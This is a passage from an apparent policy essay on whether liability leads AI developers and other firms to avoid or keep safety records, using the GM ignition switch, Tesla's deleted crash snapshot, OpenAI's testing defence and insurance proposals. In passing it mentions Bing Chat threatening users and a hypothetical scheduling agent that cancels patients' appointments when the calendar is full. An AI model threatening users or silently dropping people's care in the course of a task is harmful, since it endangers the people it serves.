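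This lowers the average cost of a record but doesn't remove the incentive to avoid making one. Nobody can tell in advance which of a thousand memos will matter, and a single one can be very expensive, so a manager who worries about the worst case may discourage staff from writing any of them.

### Wagner on untested chemicals

The classic version of the argument concerns toxic products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no available toxicity research, and partly blamed the courts.

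Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical can't win a lawsuit without scientific research showing that the chemical can cause such a disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, because it knows what the product contains and often has a legal right to keep the composition secret. If the manufacturer doesn't do it, probably nobody else will. By 1987 the US government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years. A manufacturer that runs no tests therefore has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

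A manufacturer that does run tests gets much less protection. Some states offer a "state-of-the-art" defense, which excuses a company for hazards that the best science of the time couldn't have revealed. But plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue, so they may avoid those states. And if a jury decides that the testing program fell slightly short, the company loses the defense and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it.

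Wagner distinguishes questions that no experiment can answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. For example, researchers cannot ethically feed people a suspected poison, so some doubt about its effect on humans will always remain. But a company can test the chemical on animals, and courts hold the lack of either kind of evidence against the plaintiff. A similar distinction applies to AI. It may be impossible to explain exactly why a model canceled an appointment, but an engineer can easily measure how often it does so when the calendar is full.

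The chemical example fits only some harms from AI. Wagner limits the argument to injuries that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes, because immediate injuries are usually easier to trace. The heart patient's canceled visit is visible in the hospital's calendar, and a teenager's phone may hold the whole conversation with a chatbot. A developer gains less from ignorance in these cases than when a chatbot slowly worsens the mental health of many users. To prove that harm, a plaintiff would probably need a large study based on the developer's data.

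The missing chemical tests also have other explanations. Testing is expensive, customers can't easily tell a tested product from an untested one, and regulators seldom demanded tests. The 80% figure is consistent with Wagner's argument, but it can't show how much testing companies would have done without the threat of lawsuits.

### Can courts make ignorance costly?

Courts can make ignorance riskier for defendants by shifting the burden of proof to them, as they do when an employer lacks wage records or a Florida hospital lacks surgical notes. Wagner wants manufacturers to be responsible for basic safety tests, and *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) goes further, proposing that tort law make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. The proposal builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would let a court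 order a defendant to pay for research into its product's risks.

These rules are the best argument against the claim that a company can safely keep no records. But courts have mostly shifted the burden where a law or professional duty already required the record, and no general rule requires AI developers to keep records of safety tests or incidents.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that when the stakes are high, companies will avoid researching the harm they cause and will also spend money to discredit public research on it. A rule that penalized companies only for missing records wouldn't stop them from trying to discredit public research.

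### When a record costs more than it saves

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI. A developer that investigates a risk can point to the investigation as evidence that it took care. But records of the investigation may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Whether the records help or hurt the developer depends on what it finds and what it does next.

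Suppose the hospital developer also sells an agent that schedules operating rooms, and an engineer suspects a fault in it. There is a 2% chance of a serious accident, and a court would award the injured patients $50 million if they won. The developer can ignore the suspicion, or investigate and record the result. The table shows what the developer can expect to pay under each choice.

| What the developer does | Chance of an accident | Patients' chance of winning | Award | Expected cost |
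|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no record | 2% | 40% | $50 million | $0.4 million |
| Records a warning and ignores it | 2% | 70% | $100 million, including punitive damages | $1.4 million |
| Records a warning and makes a $0.1 million fix | 0.5% | 20% | $50 million | $0.15 million, including the fix |

The developer doesn't know beforehand whether the investigation will lead to a cheap fix. If the probability of finding one is p, and the developer would otherwise ignore the warning, recording is cheaper only when

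0.15p + 1.4(1 − p) < 0.4, or p > 0.8.

Recording saves the developer money only if a cheap fix is more than 80% likely. At 50%, recording would cost the developer $375,000 more than not recording. If the $50 million award equals the harm to patients, however, recording would cut the average total cost of accidents and fixes by $325,000, from $1 million to $675,000. The developer would therefore save money at its patients' expense by not recording.

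Now suppose a court treats the missing record as a reason to favor the patients, so that their chance of winning without it rises from 40% to 80%. The cost of having no record doubles to $0.8 million, and recording saves money if a cheap fix is more than 48% likely. In this example, a burden shift would change the decision of any developer that puts the chance of a cheap fix between 48% and 80%.

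The figures are invented, although experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring a warning hurts a defendant's case. The least realistic assumption is that the developer ignores the warning whenever it can't find a cheap fix. Once the warning is in writing, ignoring it costs $1.4 million, so even an $800,000 fix is worth making. If a fix at that price is always available, the threshold falls from 80% to about 64%.

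### Developers need records to defend themselves

The example also leaves out the benefit to a developer of having a record that shows it looked for a danger and found none. Ramakrishnan searched for lawsuits in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, but found none. Instead, each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. In *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI pointed to a published scorecard of its test results. A developer without test results would have found that defense much harder to make.

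This is a serious objection to the claim that records do more harm than good in court, but it is strongest for tests the developer expects to pass. The incentive to record may therefore produce a misleading set of records rather than a small one.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, describe this kind of behavior in other fields. Doctors order unnecessary and even harmful examinations to create a record of their diligence. Landowners let a nuisance continue so they can collect better proof of the damage, and police sometimes let a crime go ahead to improve the chance of a conviction. In each case, people produce more evidence because of the courts, but they harm others by doing so.

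An AI developer could similarly run hundreds of easy tests and avoid the one with a full calendar. Its file would look impressive but would do little to help a hospital judge whether the agent was safe. Parchomovsky and Stein also point out that more evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate. They think this benefit sometimes, but not always, outweighs the harm from the distorted behavior.

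### Strict liability and open weights

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would let a developer write down what it knew without much risk. Patients wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but evidence that it knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but compensation alone may be too small to make companies careful.

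Strict liability also gives a developer more to gain if nobody can prove what its model did. Under negligence, a developer whose model caused an injury can still win by showing that it took reasonable care, but strict liability removes that defense.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that publishes a model's weights. If someone uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If the developer had instead offered the model through an API, it could have logged the attacker's requests. The need to prove causation therefore gives the developer an incentive to choose the kind of release that is easier to misuse and harder to trace.

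Suppose an API release carries a 2% chance of an attack that causes $50 million in damage, and the victims could trace the attack to the model 80% of the time. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the chance of an attack rises to 3%, but the chance of tracing it falls to 20%. Under strict liability, the developer can expect to pay $800,000 for the API release and only $300,000 for publishing the weights, even though publishing them is more dangerous.

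Negligence can counteract this because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was careless, but it helps only if juries treat the riskier release much more harshly. If victims who traced the attack would win 30% of cases over the API release and 90% over the open one, the expected cost is $240,000 for the API release and $270,000 for the open release, so the API release is slightly cheaper. If they would win only 60% of cases over the open release, its expected cost falls to $180,000 and the developer again saves money by publishing the weights.

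A negligence rule also gives a company's lawyers a reason to support testing. A general counsel can tell executives that following best practices for tests and safeguards offers some protection against a ruinous award. Under strict liability, good practices reduce a company's liability only by preventing accidents.

Companies have many other reasons to publish weights, such as attracting users and letting outsiders improve the model. Ramakrishnan doesn't identify any developer that published weights to avoid having logs.

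### Can a company manage without the record?

The argument that liability discourages recording is weak for activity logs and test results, because a developer that stopped keeping them would soon have a worse product.

The argument is stronger for written explanations and warnings, because people can often convey these aloud. Suppose the hospital developer can investigate the operating-room agent without writing anything down, and will make a cheap fix if it finds one. The fix costs $100,000 and leaves an expected legal cost of $100,000, since the patients still have a 40% chance of winning if an accident happens. The total of $200,000 is only $50,000 more than with a written record. If there is no cheap fix, the developer pays $400,000 without a written record and $1.4 million with one. Recording therefore saves the developer money on average only if a cheap fix is more than about 95% likely.

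The calculation leaves out what happens when the engineer changes jobs, or when another team has the same problem and doesn't know whom to ask. Those costs can be large, but they come later and often out of someone else's budget.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which could stall the engine and disable the airbags. GM took more than a decade to recall the cars. When it recalled about 2.2 million of them in the United States in 2014, its board and chief executive hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His 325-page report linked the switch to at least 13 deaths at the time (Insurance Journal, 2014).

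Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had banned note-taking. Such a belief can evidently stop employees from writing things down and leave no written instruction for a plaintiff to discover.

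Employees also chose their words to avoid attention. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a 2005 draft bulletin to dealers said that the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word. The quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car rather than send a bulletin.

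In 2008, GM showed engineers training slides that listed more than 60 words and phrases to avoid. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later published the slides as an attachment to its *Consent Order* (2014). Some of the terms are absurd, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but others are words an engineer would need, including "defect", "safety" and "problem". GM suggested writing "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

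Some of GM's advice was good, such as telling engineers to be factual and to make sure someone dealt with the risks they identified. A report that a part "broke & separated 10mm" is more useful than one that just calls it a failure. But an engineer who searches old files for safety defects won't find a memo that calls one a "condition", and a busy manager may not realize the memo is urgent.

The slides also contain an unusually direct example of legal risk affecting a decision about whether to collect data. In 1999 a safety manager at DaimlerChrysler wrote a memo listing the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted, to find out why parked vehicles were slipping into reverse. The manager wrote that one "significant risk" was that the survey might lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". Lawyers for a plaintiff named Mraz later introduced the memo at trial.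 GM showed it to engineers under the heading "State only the Facts", as an example of what not to write rather than as a reason to investigate a hypothesis sooner.

### What the GM case proves about liability

The GM case is good evidence that large companies discourage some safety records, but weaker evidence that they do so mainly for fear of injury suits. Employees avoided the word "stall" because it might attract NHTSA's attention or lead to a recall, and federal law gave GM five working days to notify the regulator once it had decided that a car had a safety defect. A duty to report certain conclusions can discourage people from writing them down. The slides mention both product liability trials and headlines about recalls, so the fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from the fear of recalls.

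GM's managers also didn't act as if they were trying to minimize the company's legal costs. Insurance Journal reported that the company's lawyers failed to heed warnings that it could owe punitive damages over the switch. The engineers and lawyers seem to have paid more attention to the risk of writing a careless sentence than to that of leaving a dangerous switch in millions of cars.

GM's gaps in communication also hurt the company. A 2007 police report in its files suggested that the airbags in one crash had failed because the ignition was off. CNNMoney reported that the lawyers and engineers working on airbag failures didn't learn of it until a few months before Valukas finished. In 2006, a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made it much harder for later investigators to understand why newer cars had fewer problems.

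In the consent order, GM admitted that it had notified NHTSA too late and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. The penalty was for the delay, not for missing notes or euphemisms. GM also had to disavow some of the statements in its slides and train employees to document and discuss safety problems properly. It later paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Avoiding records didn't save GM money in the end, though it might for companies whose products never cause a scandal.

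### Insurers may not want the data either

Managers may not make these decisions alone, because a developer that faces large injury claims will probably buy insurance. In theory, an insurer would charge less for a safer product and ask for test results to prove it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers are unlikely to do this, based on about two decades of insurance against data breaches and other cyber risks.

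Cyber insurers sometimes avoid collecting detailed incident reports because plaintiffs might obtain them and use them against the insured company. The lawyers insurers supply may also prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, much as lawyers in the cybersecurity interviews discouraged written reports. Without this information, insurers have struggled to learn which safeguards work. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security saves little on premiums.

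Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater liability for AI to have a similar result. Insurers might hire lawyers for developers or require safeguards that look good in court without making the systems safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for harms such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and may become frequent enough to provide good data. It is much harder for an outsider to observe what AI agents do.

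Schwarcz and Wolff base their prediction on an analogy with cyber insurers, not on data about how AI insurers behave, and AI insurers could turn out better. In a reply on the blog of the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company described several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk. If one of them finds a reliable way to measure an agent's safety, a developer could get a lower premium in return for detailed test results.

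### Very little direct evidence from AI companies

Ramakrishnan predicts that AI developers will avoid investigating risks, but documents no case in which a developer skipped a test or deliberately left something unrecorded because of liability. Schwarcz and Wolff don't document such a case either.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also argues that companies will suppress written warnings unless the law requires documentation. It quotes advice on the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design problem may later implicate the company. The quotation shows that lawyers give businesses such advice, but not that AI developers follow it.

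Casper and colleagues' closest AI example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users after its 2023 launch. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The company may still have written a thorough internal report, and they attribute its not publishing one to public relations rather than lawsuits.

The evidence is better for other work at companies that also develop AI. In the 2024 search case, Judge Mehta wrote that Google had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. Two documents in the District of Columbia's suit against Meta describe lawyers telling researchers to remove findings about teenagers. These examples make it plausible that legal risk affects AI safety records at the same companies, but the first concerns competition law and the second social media.

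Competition may also explain missing tests. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the complaints against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. If that is true, competition reduced the testing, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to hurry even if nobody could sue it. Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure and the fear of bad publicity already discourage companies from investigating risks, but argues that tort liability makes the problem worse.

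The lack of documented cases isn't strong evidence that AI developers keep candid records, because a company that avoids writing things down leaves little for anyone to find. GM's slides became public only after a regulator investigated. Most injury suits against AI developers are recent, so discovery may still produce a similar document. A better test would compare how many incident reports and written warnings developers produced before and after the first of those suits, but only the developers have those numbers.

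## The argument that liability encourages recording

The threat of lawsuits could also lead a developer to record more. A company that expects someone to sue will want proof that it was careful, and it has to create most of that proof before the accident. The argument has four premises:

1. A record of care helps the company defend itself.
2. Jurors distrust a gap in the records that the company can't explain.
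3. Developers need logs anyway, to fix faults, detect abuse and improve their models.
4. Insurers and business customers ask for records.

The third premise isn't about liability, but if it is true, a developer would stop keeping a log only if the fear of lawsuits outweighed all of the log's everyday uses.

### OpenAI's testing defense in *Raine*

Adam Raine's parents rely on OpenAI's own flags and policy changes, but OpenAI relies on its records too. In its answer to their suit, the company said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001RSS's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI also pointed to its published scorecard of safety tests for the model. Without those records, it could have offered a jury only its own assurance about how carefully it had tested.

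OpenAI also relied on the chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the teen's death. The Decoder reported that the company accused the parents of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

The parents had found the conversations on their son's phone. If OpenAI had deleted its copy, it would have lost evidence for its defense without taking any away from the parents. The hospital developer's situation differs because the heart patient never saw what the agent did. A developer therefore has the most to gain from keeping a log when the other side already has a copy.

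A record of testing can also fail to cover the danger that led to the lawsuit. OpenAI's scorecard rated GPT-4o on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy, but not on how it treats a suicidal teenager over several months. In the longer report published with the scorecard, OpenAI wrote that users might become emotionally reliant on the model and that the subject needed more study. OpenAI can cite that passage as evidence that it was looking for problems, but the parents can also use it to argue that OpenAI knew of one.

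The parents can also attack the quality of the tests. OpenAI says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing into one week. Both accounts could be accurate if the outsiders tried early versions for months and the company's staff had a week to test the final one. A jury would then have to decide whether the testing was enough, and a long list of testers wouldn't settle that question.

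### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. While he felt around for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

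The plaintiffs wanted a "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer puts together after a crash and sends to Tesla. The company can turn it into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot under the two identifiers it normally used, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

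In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs' lawyers brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who opened a copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

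The plaintiffs asked the judge to rule in their favor outright, or at least to treat Autopilot's defect as proved. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs had it in time for trial. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of searching for the snapshot, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

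Both sides used the recovered data at trial. Tesla's lawyer told jurors it was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver could have stopped. The plaintiffs played a video in which the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, a little under two seconds before impact at 62 mph, and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. They argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending.

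In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported, so it evidently expected to do better with a jury.

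Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision had been reported by early December.

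### Did the gap cost Tesla the case?

Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that the dispute over data had affected the verdict. The plaintiffs had called three witnesses to testify only about the data, and told the jury that Tesla had covered up what it knew. After the evidence was in, Judge Bloom ruled that the dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press after the verdict that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

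That is suggestive, but to win a new trial Tesla needed to show that the evidence had influenced the jury, and the expert did not witness the jury's deliberations. Jurors had other reasons to be angry. They heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot and evidence of earlier crashes. They also heard a Tesla engineer concede that the company had kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, three years after launching the system, according to Particle's *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*.

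The case shows that a badly handled record can cost a company much more in front of a jury than in front of a judge. Judge Bloom ordered Tesla to pay some fees. If the data dispute accounted for even a tenth of the punitive damages, it cost Tesla another $20 million. A company that learned from this would index its crash data properly and search it thoroughly when a court asked.

It might also draw a less helpful lesson, that jurors can only distrust a gap if they know a record once existed. In this case they knew because the police had kept the car's computer for five years. The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot until they recovered it. If they hadn't, the jury would probably have heard that the car never sent one, which sounds like an ordinary technical failure.

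The heart patient has no equivalent of the wrecked car to search, because the scheduling agent runs on the developer's servers. If the log expires on day 30 under a published policy, the developer can easily explain the gap. The second premise is therefore strong when a copy or other trace survives outside the company's control, and weak when the company deletes everything on schedule.

### Logs that engineers need anyway

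Engineers and safety teams need activity logs for their daily work, so developers keep them despite the legal risk.

The everyday uses of logs are a good reason to expect developers to create them, but those uses don't explain why developers would keep the logs until a trial. Most of a log's engineering value may be gone within weeks, once the team has fixed the fault or replaced the model, and long before a patient sues.

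Data that a company gathers to improve its product can also be used as evidence that the product should already have been better. Tesla argued that the Model S detected the SUV only because of a "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Tesla said that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused other accidents, because the car would also have braked for things that weren't there. It warned that liability in such a case would discourage manufacturers from developing safety features.

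The complaint that a jury may misinterpret development data is fair. An AI developer might run an experimental classifier silently to see how many false alarms it raises, before knowing whether its flags are reliable enough to act on. If the classifier flags a conversation that ends in a death, the family's lawyers will ask why nobody acted.

There is no sign that Tesla responded by collecting less. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company is instead tightening control over access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract the snapshot from a car that crashed today. Tesla may have good security reasons for this, but a company worried about lawsuits can keep recording and make the records harder for anyone else to reach.

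### What insurers and customers could demand

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed plan for using insurance to improve AI companies' records. In it, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers make their customers:

- test AI systems regularly, including with experts who try to make them misbehave;
- let the insurer monitor their safeguards, possibly with help from the company that supplies the underlying model;
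- contribute to a shared database of incidents;
- produce a structured forensic report on what went wrong before the insurer settles a major claim.

Test scores would also affect the price of the policy. Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but AI agents change too quickly for that. An insurer of AI agents needs current test results instead, so it has a stronger reason to ask for records than an insurer of office buildings.

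Most insurers don't ask for much of this yet. Trout and colleagues write that the great majority of AI agent risk falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks altogether, which leaves them no reason to ask for an agent's logs.

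The forensic report is the most valuable item on the list and the hardest to get. Suppose the scheduling agent injures ten patients, and the insurer requires a report before it settles with the first. The other nine obtain the report in discovery, which raises each patient's chance of winning $1 million from 40% to 60%. The report therefore costs the insurer an expected $1.8 million (9 × 0.2 × $1 million). It still saves the insurer money overall if it prevents five similar injuries at other companies the insurer covers, since each would have cost an expected $400,000. An insurer with fifty AI customers might save a lot by requiring the report, but one with a single AI customer would lose money on it.

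That arithmetic is a reason to pool reports across the industry, as Trout and colleagues recommend. It also explains why the cyber insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff studied sometimes avoided detailed incident reports. Trout and colleagues recognize that the law can hinder learning from failures, and they ask governments to clarify liability and remove some of the obstacles to voluntary reporting. Some of them have a commercial interest in insurance, since the lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and several others work for insurers and brokers.

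Business customers may want the opposite of what an insurer wants. A hospital would like to know how its scheduling agent performed in tests, and its lawyers might want the developer to keep a log that could clear a hospital clerk of blame. But many business customers prefer that the developer retain none of their data. Customer demand therefore probably increases the supply of test reports and certificates more than that of logs.

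### *Catastrophic Liability* and its four industries

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation makes AI safer and also reduces careful developers' legal exposure. Its legal argument starts with a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. The owners pointed out that most tugs had none, but the court held them liable because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts can therefore ask what a reasonable company would do even when the whole industry does less.

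A voluntary standard can help a court answer that question. In its guidance on managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think a court could treat the lack of such a plan as negligence, especially if the company has publicly promised to follow good practice. A developer that writes the plan, follows it and records that it did so would be in a much better position.

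This reasoning holds only for a developer that follows its plan. If a developer writes a plan and then overrides it before a launch, a patient who sues can quote the plan against it. The patient would also have to show that following the plan would have prevented the injury.

Kierans and colleagues cite examples from four industries to support the claim that documentation reduces liability. The table compares what each example shows with what the claim requires.

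| Industry | What Kierans and colleagues report | Does it show that documentation reduces liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Research with judges, lawyers and insurers found that records of good governance can significantly reduce exposure | Partly, though it reports expert opinion rather than the results of lawsuits |
| Aviation software | Safety standards require documents that trace each stage of development | No, because regulators require the documents whether or not they help in court |
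| Healthcare | It is hard to tell whether a doctor or an AI system caused an error | No, it shows why injured patients need records |
| Cybersecurity | Reporting flaws privately gives developers time to fix them | No, it shows a way to prevent attacks |

The nuclear example is the best of the four, but the industry is unusual. US law caps what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident, so a damaging document can't bankrupt it. AI developers have no such cap, although Kierans and colleagues propose one for companies that pass a safety certification. In healthcare, the difficulty of proving causation may even protect defendants. If a log would show that the AI system made the error, and not the doctor, the developer is better off in that lawsuit without the log.

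The cybersecurity example is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the lawyers Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed often discouraged written reports. These lawyers may have misjudged their clients' interests, but they had a lot of experience of what happens to such reports in court. *Catastrophic Liability* makes a good case that careful companies should want to document their care, but it offers much less evidence that they do.

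### Safety information that comes out of lawsuits

A company can also learn things from lawsuits that aren't in its own records. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied this in hospitals, where many doctors and reformers believed that fear of malpractice suits kept staff from discussing mistakes. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed more than 400 people who managed risk, claims or quality at hospitals across the United States, and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety.

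More than 95% of the hospitals in the study used information from lawsuits to try to make care safer. Over 80% had a policy of apologizing to patients after an error. Respondents said suits had revealed mistakes that staff never reported, such as a missed diagnosis that harmed the patient only months later. The documents and expert opinions from a suit also gave some hospitals a fuller account of a case than their own incident reports did. Schwartz concluded that hospitals had become more open about errors even though patients could still sue.

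This is the best evidence against the view that liability inevitably silences people. But the respondents were describing their own departments' work, and a hospital that hides its errors is less likely to answer a survey about them. State laws also protect many hospitals' internal reviews of errors from discovery, so staff could often write frankly without helping a plaintiff. An AI developer's engineers usually have no such protection.

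Anesthesiologists learned from lawsuits more systematically. Beginning in the 1980s, their Closed Claims Project collected insurers' files on malpractice claims that had already ended, so reviewers could be candid without affecting the claims. They found that better monitoring of patients' breathing and oxygen could have prevented many of the injuries. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths and want AI insurers to copy it.

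The General Motors ignition switch is an example from the car industry. Brooke Melton, a Georgia woman, died in a 2010 crash, and her parents sued. Their expert compared the switch from her car with a new one and found that the parts inside were different, although both switches had the same part number. GM learned of this through the lawsuit in 2013 and began its recall the following February.

These examples show that lawsuits produce safety information, but not that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies record more. GM's records were poor throughout. The Melton family's lawyers made up for that by having a physical part independently examined, but a patient harmed by an AI agent that has since been updated may have nothing comparable to examine.

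### A narrower hypothesis about kinds of record

Liability may affect different kinds of records differently, which would help reconcile the evidence on both sides. Under this hypothesis, developers keep making automatic logs, produce more documents approved by lawyers and executives, and write down less of their candid analysis. They do so because they can use a log or an official test report in their own defense, while a frank memo mostly helps the other side and people can often explain its contents aloud instead.

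| Kind of record | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it, or another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | OpenAI and Tesla both used them in their defense | Engineers need them anyway, and liability still favors short retention |
| Approved documents | OpenAI cites its published scorecard | Companies also publish test results to satisfy customers and governments |
| Candid written analysis | Some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings, and lawyers discouraged reports on data breaches | Hospitals became more open about errors |

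The hypothesis is weakest for logs, because systems automatically recorded some of the evidence that most hurt developers in these cases. A Tesla recorded that it had detected a pedestrian, and OpenAI's systems recorded that a teenager's messages looked like self-harm, without an employee choosing to write either down. Liability gives developers reasons both to log and not to log, and the everyday uses of logs probably explain more of what they do. So the hypothesis should be only that liability is unlikely to stop developers from creating logs.

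Approved documents are harder to interpret. More than 100 outside testers and a published scorecard may reflect care, legal advice, marketing or all of these. One way to tell is to look at what the documents leave out. If legal risk strongly shapes them, they should be detailed about dangers the company has under control and vague about those it doesn't.

The evidence about candid analysis is the most direct, since GM's employees and the breach lawyers described their own behavior, but none of it comes from an AI developer. The hospitals are an exception. Their experience suggests that people will write frankly when the law protects what they write, even if patients can still sue over the injury.

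Avoiding written criticism also doesn't keep criticism out of court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a mother whose daughter died by suicide, quotes an employee's remark, first published in a newspaper, that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Employees who are told not to put such thoughts in an email may share them with a reporter instead.

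If the hypothesis is right, the hospital developer will keep logging every session and deleting the logs after 30 days. It will report in a published summary that its agent handled a full calendar correctly in 98% of test runs. The engineer who worked out that the agent deletes appointments because the calendar is full will tell a manager by phone rather than in writing.

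## Laws that require AI developers to keep, report or delete records

The hospital developer may avoid writing something down because the record could help a patient who sues. A law can change that decision by making the record compulsory. The European Union will require some AI systems to keep logs automatically. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead require developers to publish safety plans and report rare, very serious incidents.

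| Law | In force from | Required records | Time limits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Automatic logs | Keep for at least six months | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Records and reports of serious incidents | Report without undue delay | The same |
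| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Report in 15 days; keep unredacted versions for five years | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California | Report in 72 hours; keep unredacted versions for five years | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits a year later | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Report in 72 hours; keep the audit report while the model is deployed plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million |

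### Logging by design

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission on liability proposed a duty of "logging by design". Producers would have to build technology to record how it operated if those records were typically essential for finding out whether it had caused harm. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk and the effect on other people's rights.

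The group also proposed a penalty within the lawsuit if the log was missing or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it. The court would presume whatever the log should have proved unless the defendant showed otherwise. In the hospital case, the court would presume that the agent, not the clerk, canceled the visit. This resembles the burden shift that Porat and Stein propose, except that the patient wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable developer would have kept the log.

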